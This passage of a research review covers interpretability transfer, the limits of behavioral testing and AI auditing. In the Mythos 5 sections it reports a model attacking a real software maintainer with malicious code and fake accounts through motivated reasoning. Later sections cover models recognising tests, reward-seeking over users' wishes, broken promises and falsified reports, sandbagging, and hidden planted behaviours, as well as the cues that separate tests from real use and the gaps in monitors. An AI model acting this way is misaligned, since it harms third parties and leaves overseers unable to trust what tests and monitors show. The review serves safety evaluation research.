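Circuits are slow to compare, so many researchers compare whole layers instead. These comparisons are the main evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to the hypothesis, as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some models process text and others process images.

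A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA). Researchers run the same inputs through both networks and put the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input. They shift each column so that its average is zero, then calculate

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if both networks arrange the inputs in the same way, apart from rotation and overall size. Suppose each network represents three inputs by a single number, with values of 1, −1 and 0 in one and 2, −2 and 0 in the other. Then YᵀX is 4, XᵀX is 2 and YᵀY is 8, so CKA is 16/16, or 1. If the other network's values are 1, 0 and −1 instead, CKA falls to 1/4.

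*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks get high CKA scores partly by chance. Its analysis implies that unrelated random activations score roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the network's width (the number of columns in each table). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.5 for networks of width 1,024 and 0.8 for networks of width 4,096. Depth raises scores further, because researchers often report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper networks have more pairs.

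To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs, pairing one network's response to an image with the other's response to an unrelated caption. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, the correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45.

Another measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. This measure finds each input's ten nearest neighbors in both networks and calculates the share they have in common, which would be about 1% by chance. More capable models therefore do seem to agree more about which inputs are alike, but not about how far apart they are. That isn't enough agreement to make internal tools such as probes and steering vectors interchangeable between models. These tools are directions in one model's space, and the direction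 that represents "harmful" there can be meaningless in another model even if the two agree on every input's neighbors.

### Similar processing of questions, different processing of answers

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, tested whether models that represent questions alike also reason alike. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They divided each network at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average representational similarity (CKA) between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

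They concluded that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently. If so, findings about how a model processes its input should transfer between models, but findings about reasoning in later layers probably won't. However, the later layers also prepare the next token, and models may begin the same answer with different words, so some of the drop could come from differences in wording rather than reasoning.

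The high CKA before the decision (0.875) is little evidence that trained models have learned the same thing, because Usama and Chang found that untrained networks with random parameters averaged 0.864. Trained networks averaged only 0.612. Chance inflation in CKA doesn't fully explain the higher score of untrained networks, because they also shared more nearest neighbors (0.592 against 0.435). Usama and Chang accept that much of the similarity comes from the shared transformer design. The matched features and induction circuits that Wang and colleagues found are better evidence that early processing is shared.

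The researchers also trained probes to predict from one model's activations whether that model would answer correctly, then applied each probe to another model. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome (62.9%). Even this gain may not mean that the models represent correctness in a similar way. A probe that had only learned to recognise hard questions would also transfer, because models tend to fail the same ones.

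The models also made little use of the information. When Usama and Chang removed the directions that the probe relied on, only 5.5% of answers changed on problems that most of the models could solve. A monitor built on such a probe would track information that has little influence on what the model does.

In a final experiment, Usama and Chang disabled single attention heads in six models with 1.5 to 3.2 billion parameters, using 30 problems that each model had solved. Disabling the most important head changed 43% to 63% of answers in the four models labelled multi-head, but only 20% in the two labelled grouped-query. They warn that findings from older multi-head models may not apply to newer models.

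Six small models are weak support for that warning, and their attention labels are questionable. The 63% result for the multi-head group came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose published design uses grouped-query attention. The effect is also the opposite of what *Architecture, Not Scale* suggests. If one or two heads perform most of the computation in grouped-query models, disabling the right one should do more damage there than in multi-head models. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the conflict, but an overseer can't yet rely on a general rule about either type of attention.

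### Moving a circuit to a larger model

Finding circuits in a large model is expensive, so it would help to find them in a small one and translate. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this within the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They began by scoring how important each attention head and MLP in the small model was for a task. Llama-3 1B has 528 of these components and the 3B model has 700. A table of weights W converts the 528 scores, s, into 700 predictions for the larger model:

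m = σ(sW)

Each entry of m is between 0 and 1 and sets how much of a component to keep. At 0.8, the component's activity is a mixture of 80% from the normal prompt and 20% from a corrupted prompt that lacks the information needed for the task. Shao and colleagues adjusted W until the larger model gave its normal output with as few components as possible. They didn't need a correct circuit for the larger model to do this, but they had to run that model thousands of times and alter its internals.

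The table shows their results on multiple-choice questions. The score measures how much of the model's performance a circuit preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes. It can exceed 1 because a circuit sometimes outperforms the full model.

| Small model → large model | Untrained W | Trained W | Direct search in large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3 1B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
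| Llama-3 3B → 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B → 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B → 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

A circuit translated from Llama-3 1B to 3B was as good as one found directly in the 3B model, though the direct search did poorly there. Translation recovered about half of the direct score for Llama-3 8B and 28% to 33% for Qwen2.5, where an untrained W gets 22% to 25%. Translation closed 27% to 34% of the gap between an untrained W and the direct score for Llama-3 8B, and 6% to 14% for Qwen2.5. These figures come from the best of several training arrangements for each pair of models.

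W partly generalized to new tasks. When Shao and colleagues trained it on five tasks and applied it to a sixth, the translated circuits in Llama-3 3B averaged 0.44 over the six tasks, compared with 0.38 for direct search. Matching components by relative depth alone did no better than an untrained W, in keeping with Trott's finding that position is a poor guide. Each pair of models came from one family, so the study doesn't show that a circuit can be translated from Llama to Qwen. W also transfers only a ranking of components, so researchers would still have to work out what those components do in the larger model.

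The alternative is to search again in every model. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software toolkit that makes this easier. They ran one search method on GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi models, changing only the model's name. This works because an underlying software library gives matching parts of different transformers the same labels.

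Changing a model's weights takes more preparation. Researchers must specify which weight matrices belong to which component for each model family. Editing a stored fact also requires activity statistics for the particular layer, which they must collect separately for each model. All six models were transformers with fewer than 3 billion parameters, and their circuits were not small. At the setting used, the circuit for Llama-3.2-1B kept 371 of 528 components.

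### Beyond the standard transformer

Most of these tools were designed for transformers that write one token at a time. How well a tool works on other architectures depends on which parts of that design it relies on.

| Design | What still runs | What needs rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts | Probes, autoencoders and steering applied between layers | Patching and circuit search, to account for the router |
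| State-space and recurrent | Probes, autoencoders and steering | Anything that refers to attention heads, and tracing of information between tokens |
| Diffusion | Reading or altering activity within one pass, if the network is a transformer | Anything that uses the next token as its measure of behavior, and circuits that span several passes |

Mixture-of-experts models keep attention and the running activation vector, so many interpretability tools work on them unchanged. However, a patch in one layer can change which experts the router picks in later layers. Researchers could hold those choices fixed, as circuit tracing does with attention, but they would then be testing a computation that the model might not carry out by itself, because the router might have picked other experts.

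The number of possible routes is another obstacle. Barez and colleagues report that layers have 8 to 256 experts, or more. A router that picks 8 of 256 experts has about 410 trillion possible selections in a single layer. A circuit found on one set of prompts may therefore involve experts that are rarely active together on another set.

Information is harder to trace from one token to another in state-space and recurrent models than in transformers. A transformer's attention head links two positions directly, and a researcher can cut that link without changing the others. In Mamba, information from the third token reaches the ninth through every state in between, mixed with information from other tokens, so replacing a state changes all of it at once. Wang and colleagues avoided this by patching the separate inputs to the state at each position, which meant designing the experiment around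 Mamba's equations.

Researchers have adapted other tools to Mamba and RWKV, including steering vectors, methods for editing stored facts, and the tuned lens, which decodes a model's developing prediction at each layer. Barez and colleagues say that basic questions remain open, such as whether recurrent states hold features in superposition.

Diffusion language models require a different way of defining the behavior to explain. Many experiments on ordinary models use the next token as a proxy for the behavior. To study refusal, for instance, researchers may check whether a patch makes the model more likely to begin with "yes" or "no". A diffusion model has no single next token because it fills in many positions in each pass. A patch with no visible effect in one pass might also change the answer in a later one. Barez and colleagues say that mechanistic understanding of these models is still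 lacking.

Hybrid models combine attention with state-space or recurrent layers. Analyzing them would require the tools for both kinds of layer, and a circuit could pass through both.

### Transfer of method, scale and finding

Methods transfer best. Probes, autoencoders and patching can run on almost any network whose internals researchers can access, however much it differs from the last one. The tool itself needs fitting again. For example, a probe trained on vectors of 2,048 numbers won't even run on vectors of 4,096 without a conversion. Trott considers the objection that automated search will make it unnecessary to generalise, because researchers could simply analyse every new model, and replies that they would still need a way to describe how the resulting circuits resemble each other. Automation also doesn't help overseers with a model whose internals they can't access.

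Scores on mechanistic measures are hard to compare between models. When Seth and colleagues disabled everything outside the circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences, the score was 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B and 1.00 for Phi-2. Such scores depend on how researchers disable the other components, so the gap doesn't show that the method explained Phi-2 four times as well. The choice of how to disable them can even reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits. Gröger and colleagues' shuffling gives similarity scores a common zero, but mechanistic measures have no equivalent of the shared questions that link two IRT scales. It may be safer to compare rankings than the sizes of scores. *What, Where, and How* (2026) examined how far programming languages share circuits in models that write code, and found that the ranking carried over between models but the amount of sharing did not.

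Findings transfer when they describe a simple algorithm that is useful to almost any language model, such as induction. They transfer much less well when they name particular components or concern multi-step tasks. None of these comparisons tested an explanation of deception or hidden goals, so investigators with an explanation of the old model's cover-up would have to treat it as a hypothesis about the new one. It would still save them work, since they would know which information to look for and which intervention should stop the behavior. If the intervention failed, they would have to start the search again.

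## Can behavior in tests show how a model will behave outside them?

Overseers want to predict how a model will act in real use, and most of their evidence comes from tests. But a model that behaves well only in tests can get the same results as one that behaves well everywhere, however many tests an evaluator runs.

### The argument, premise by premise

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a version of the paper mentioned earlier as *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, states this argument as a theorem, paraphrased below in plain words.

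1. Evaluators observe a model in a finite number of situations.
2. A model's behavior can depend on anything in its input, including cues that distinguish tests from real use.
3. The models an overseer might be facing include two that act alike in every tested situation and differently in some untested one.
4. Two models that act alike in every tested situation give every possible set of test results the same probability.
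5. Test results therefore can't show which of the two the overseer has.

Step 4 holds because the probability of a test transcript is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's messages and the model's replies. Two models that refuse each of three harmful requests with probability 0.99 will each produce three refusals with probability about 0.97, so no method of scoring the transcripts can distinguish them.

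The argument depends mostly on step 3, which is an assumption. Santos-Grueiro defends it by arguing that large networks are flexible enough to fit any finite set of observations in many ways. That makes it plausible that such a pair exists, but it doesn't show that ordinary training is likely to produce the worse of the two.

Suppose an overseer starts out 80% confident that a model is well-behaved, with a 15% chance that it misbehaves openly and a 5% chance that it behaves well only in tests. The model then passes a test that an openly misbehaving model would almost certainly fail. The chance that it is well-behaved rises to about 94%, and the chance that it behaves well only in tests rises to about 6%. The test nearly rules out open misbehavior, but the odds between the other two possibilities remain 16 to 1. More tests of the same kind won't change those odds, because both kinds of model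 would pass. Only other evidence, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model, can change them.

The cue in step 2 can be anything that is more common in tests than in use, and the model need not understand that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a grid containing deadly lava. In the tests, blue guardrails always marked the safe bridge. One agent avoided lava everywhere, while another took a risky shortcut whenever it saw few guardrails. Across 100,000 test runs, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared in only half of the layouts, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48%.

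### Equal behavior, unequal processing

The philosopher Ned Block made a more radical argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every possible sensible typed conversation of up to an hour. When somebody types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and gives its next line. It would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

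Nobody could build this machine, because it would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be conceivable for the argument to work. That reply is fair if the question is what intelligence means, but it gives an overseer little reason to suspect that a real model is a giant list of conversations. A network with far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations has to generalise somehow.

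Block's two systems behave identically throughout the hour, whereas Santos-Grueiro's two models behave differently in some case that nobody has tested. An overseer who cares only about behavior could ignore the difference between Block's machine and a person until the hour was up, when the machine would have nothing left to type. The inner processing matters to an overseer because it determines what a system does in cases nobody has observed.

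### Which claims the argument affects

A model that does a task in tests has shown that it can do the task, whatever it does elsewhere. Failing in tests doesn't prove that it can't, since it could still succeed in use. Test results about a model's tendencies carry over to use if the claim covers only situations like those tested and the model ignores any cues that distinguish those situations from the tests.

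Behavioral tests give the least support to the claim that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. For example, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI lab, and found no confirmed sabotage. This is good evidence about how often the models commit sabotage in such tests, but it applies to a real lab only if the models would act the same way there.

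### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

A security incident in July 2026 shows that behavior in a test can be hard to interpret. UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

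In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. If it attacked because it honestly believed this, correcting the belief should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the technical report on the incident. They took the summary of earlier work that the model was relying on just before it submitted the code, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they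 asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, showed the same gap. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. The size of the gap depended on the question, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5). A safety test made up of questions would have made most of these models look safer than they were. Kocielnik and colleagues found something similar when they asked models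 about their tendencies in one conversation and tested them in another.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, favoring conclusions that let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave reasons that were not evidence either way. In 90% of its answers, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that a responsible exercise would never target a stranger, which assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. All 15 kinds of invalid reason that the researchers identified supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more invalid reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

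The evidence for a gap between words and actions is stronger than the evidence for what causes it. The researchers lacked detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model, and they relied heavily on its written reasoning, which may not reflect what drove its actions. They also used Claude Opus 5, one of the models under study, to run the simulations and classify the results.

### How often models notice a test

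Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to see whether the attack was an isolated case. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise, and examined the reasons models gave when they stopped before doing so.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
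| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was difficult, so an easier target or a more capable successor might change the result. Opus 4.8's score of 8% may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

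The low scores of the newer Claude models may reflect better conduct, better recognition of tests, or both. The possibility of being in an alignment test (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of the newer Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the improvement to better alignment. In a September assessment of its own similar incidents, Anthropic also found that biased reasoning had decreased in later models. It attributes the decrease to changes in training, with some evidence, but did not find a single root cause.

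A model can recognise more than it writes in its reasoning. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that the exercise was an alignment test in 2% of runs without being prompted. When the researchers asked it afterward what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the rate at which the model recognised the test during the exercise could lie between the two figures or outside them.

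A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. Astra's 32% figure might therefore be higher than it would be on the real internet.

Overseers can't dismiss misconduct just because the model thought it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 thought it was in one when it attacked a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that models appeared to think they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, which was real work. At that rate, a company with a million sessions a day would have 7,600 in which a model might treat real people as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct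 as important evidence even when the model says nothing around it is real.

### Sampling tests from real use

Step 1 of the argument limits the number of tests but not how evaluators choose them. If they pick situations at random from real use, they can infer how the model behaves in the rest, as pollsters do with voters. If 10,000 random sessions contain no misconduct, evaluators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. A model that behaves well only in tests would therefore have to misbehave very rarely to go undetected.

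A rate below 0.03% still allows up to 300 cases a day if there are a million sessions a day. Random sampling is weakest for rare and serious situations, such as a chance to disable a monitoring system, because a sample may contain none of them. The conclusion also applies only to the period and users sampled.

Evaluators can collect the sample by replaying recorded sessions with a new model or by watching the model in actual use. In a replay, a model that acts differently from the original needs new responses from websites, files or people. Evaluators have to simulate those responses, and the model may detect the simulation. Watching actual use avoids this problem, but any misconduct they find has already happened.

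Monitoring models in use has found problems that earlier tests missed. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviors emerged only during monitored internal use. The long tasks that worried the company were hard to test in a short period. Anthropic also says that its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in the later Mythos 5 incident, which it investigated in September.

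The statistics also depend on reviewers recognising misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behavior in that incident, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look acceptable. If a monitor misses nine cases out of ten, 10,000 sessions without an alert show only that the rate of misconduct is probably below 0.3%.

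### Tests a model cannot tell from use

Evaluators can also attack step 2 by removing the cues. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how much this can help:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of behavior. I is the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, which measures how much the observations reveal about whether it is in a test. If they reveal nothing, I is 0 and the model must behave the same in both settings. Suppose tests and uses are equally common, and a simple cue identifies either correctly 60% of the time. Then I is about 0.02, and rates of misconduct can differ by at most 20 percentage points. If the cue is correct 55% of the time, the limit is 10 points.

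Such a model would also have trouble behaving well in every test. If it misbehaved whenever the 60% cue indicated real use, it would misbehave in 40% of tests. Making tests more realistic can therefore expose a model that behaves well only in tests, even if some cues remain.

A cue that is rare but reliably shows a session is real is harder to deal with. Suppose one real session in a thousand contains something that evaluators never reproduce, such as a payment that clears at a bank. A model that misbehaved only in those sessions would pass every test. Its rate of misbehavior would be only 0.1 percentage points higher in use than in tests, but with a million sessions a day, that would be 1,000 cases daily.

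The model also observes the task itself. If the tests consist of hacking exercises and people mostly use the model to write emails, the model can distinguish tests from ordinary use, however realistic each exercise is. Evaluators therefore need a realistic mix of tasks as well as realistic details.

Hiding the details is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenClaw, an agent it had run in a sealed-off test environment, had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. Realism can also be dangerous. In the July exercise, Mythos 5 had access to the real internet and used it to reach a real maintainer. UK AISI no longer enables internet access as standard in these tests, so evaluators now have to make a simulated internet convincing.

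### Experiments that separate rival motives

A different reply is to accept that two kinds of model act alike in ordinary tests and create a situation in which they should act differently. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this for one pair of motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. In reinforcement learning, the rewards often come from an automated grader that scores the model's outputs. A model may learn to do what its users and developers want, or it may learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both motives lead to the same behavior whenever the grader rewards what users and developers want.

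Telling a model in the prompt that its grader wants something unusual isn't a reliable way to separate them. The model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and users as a test and sided with the users. The researchers instead changed what the model believed by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts.

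They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The styles were harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks. A copy that follows the grader switches styles when the grader's preference switches, even though this goes against the users' wishes. The measure of reward-seeking is

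Gap = logit(rate when the grader wants it) − logit(rate when the users want it)

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The conversion keeps the measure from shrinking when a model nearly always or almost never uses a style. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The test works only if the grader and users have conflicting preferences. In early trials, the researchers gave models a belief about only one party's preference, and the models inferred that the others shared it. A change in style would not have shown which party the model was trying to please.

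Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it still worked for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, which is plausible because the original model already favored the grader.

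They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. For each stage they trained 36 versions, one for each combination of three coding styles, two directions of preference, and six pairings of grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European Union law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later models had not simply become more responsive to any belief about what someone wants.

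The same method also worked for honesty. In one task, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the work. The documents described a conflict between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one wanted honesty and the other wanted the task done.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
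|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

On the logit scale, the gap is about 0.7 for the early model and 4.2 for the late one. The late model might have looked trustworthy in an ordinary honesty test if it believed that the grader valued honesty. The same pattern appeared in a second task, in which the model could falsify reports.

These results come from one training run, and the released o3 also had safety training. The tasks were mostly short, and the extra training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. A gap near zero could mean either that the model was not reward-seeking or that it had not absorbed the documents. The researchers adjusted their procedure many times before it gave reliable results, and they are unsure whether it will work on future models that can recognise implanted beliefs.

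The experiment doesn't refute Santos-Grueiro's theorem, because it only adds a situation in which two particular explanations predict different behavior. It doesn't test explanations that nobody thought to compare. For example, it can't distinguish a model that values high scores for their own sake from one that seeks them to avoid being modified. It also requires permission to train the model. Højmark and colleagues could alter o3 because OpenAI took part in the study, but an evaluator who can only send prompts couldn't repeat the experiment.

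### Does internal evidence escape the argument?

The theorem assumes that evaluators see only a model's behavior. An overseer with white-box access can also see its parameters, which determine how it responds to every possible input. Two models that respond differently to even one input must have different parameters, so in principle no difference in behavior is hidden from the overseer. Someone who opened Block's machine and found a list of hour-long conversations would know what happens in minute 61 without further testing.

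Nobody can read a large network this way. Researchers mostly study its activity on chosen inputs, which are limited in number just as test questions are. A mechanism that stays inactive on all of them does not show up in the recordings, so two networks could give identical probe readings on every examined input and still diverge on later ones. With current methods, the argument therefore applies to activity much as it applies to behavior.

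The labels used to train probes have a similar weakness. To train a probe for deception, researchers need examples they already know to be deceptive or honest, and they usually judge this by what a model did or was told to do. If they label well-disguised deception as honest, the probe learns the same mistake. Barez and colleagues report that probes could detect behavior that researchers had trained models to hide from tests, but behavior that nobody deliberately trained may be harder to find.

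Internal evidence can still reveal what behavior doesn't. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though the prompts didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behavior changed and its training reward fell, which is evidence that the representation influenced what the model did.

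The same kind of intervention could help explain why Opus 5.5 never delivered an attack in UK AISI's 100 scenarios. Researchers could suppress its recognition of alignment tests and rerun the scenarios, much as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If attacks became common, and an equally large but unrelated change to the network had no such effect, recognition of the test had probably been preventing them. If there were still no attacks, better training would become a more likely explanation, though the model might have recognised the test through another representation left intact.

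## Which approach serves auditors better, and what access does each need?

Auditors need access to a model's internals to suppress its recognition of tests, and many outside auditors don't have it. Auditing games, in which people search a model for a planted trait, can show how much auditors lose without that access.

### Games with human auditors

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams detected the objective. People can therefore find an objective that a model has learned to hide, but four attempts are too few to rank the tools they used. The teams also couldn't repeat the audit, because they already knew the answer.

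Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including benign models. A red team prepared five models, of which three were benign and two were sandbaggers that did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the sandbaggers still had the ability. To mislead the auditors, the red team could give any of the models odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

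A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes to the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and flagging all three benign models. They then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. This time they found the sandbagger they had missed, but they still got only two of the five right, the same score they would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

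Transcripts and prompts revealed little because the red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. Detection was even harder when the sandbaggers imitated the weaker model's answer probabilities as well as its answers. The person-fit checks described earlier would probably also miss such a model, because its answers fit those of a weaker model.

The probes did better. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them in benign models. The team found it hard to know which readings to trust.

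The most useful technique was training each model on a single correct answer to a test question, which fully restored the sandbaggers' performance. It sometimes improved benign models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. But an auditor who only wants to know how capable a model is doesn't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training to remove any sandbagging. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that hides its abilities to pursue its own goal.

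### Replacing the auditors with an agent

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor so they could repeat each audit many times. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as always flattering users, subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

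Several black-box tools let the agent control the exact text that the model received. The agent could write the opening words of the model's reply, have the model write the user's next message, or give it plain text to continue outside any conversation. These methods may elicit information that a model has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. Each of these tools also had a bulk version, in which another AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time.

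| Tools given to the agent | Audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of standard audit conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and one of the text-control tools | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Chat and bulk continuation of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat and bulk writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and bulk openings for the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

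The agent also tried four other white-box tools: a second kind of steering, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which decodes the model's developing prediction at an intermediate layer) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words). None did as well as the three bulk tools. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the best of the four, and each beat ordinary chat on 8 of the 14 behaviors.

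### The ranking depends on how the behavior was planted

To plant the behaviors, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on 40,000 invented documents that described the behavior and the other half on example conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained every model against confessing, using one of two methods. The milder method gave the model sanitised answers to imitate, and the stronger one also penalised answers in which it confessed.

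Continuing plain text found the behavior in the document-trained models 86.6% of the time after the milder training and 82.6% after the stronger, probably because these models had learned the behavior from plain text. The overall average was 58.0%, which implies a success rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models.

White-box tools helped most on document-trained models with the milder training against confession. Auditors using them found the behavior in 46.9% of audits on average, compared with 40.2% using chat alone. The tools made little difference on conversation-trained models with the same training. After the stronger training, success rates on both kinds of model were 3 to 4 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

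The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confession. On these models, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. The average success rate was 22.2%.

An auditor of a real model doesn't know how any hidden trait arose, so they can't tell which of these success rates applies. If the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion, as in the earlier example, finding nothing lowers it to about 1.5% when the method's success rate is 86.6%, but only to about 8% when the rate is 22.2%.

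AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because every model in it had something to find and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In the sandbagging game, which included models that weren't sandbagging, most of the auditors' mistakes were false alarms.

### Is this a fair test of white-box tools?

The low scores of the white-box tools don't show that a model's internals contain less useful information than its answers. The sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and logit lens reported only on activity from 50 generic prompts, and the agent couldn't choose others. A model that behaves oddly only around Anthropic researchers may show nothing unusual on such prompts. By contrast, the agent could give the bulk black-box tools a hint about what to look for and rerun them as its suspicions changed.

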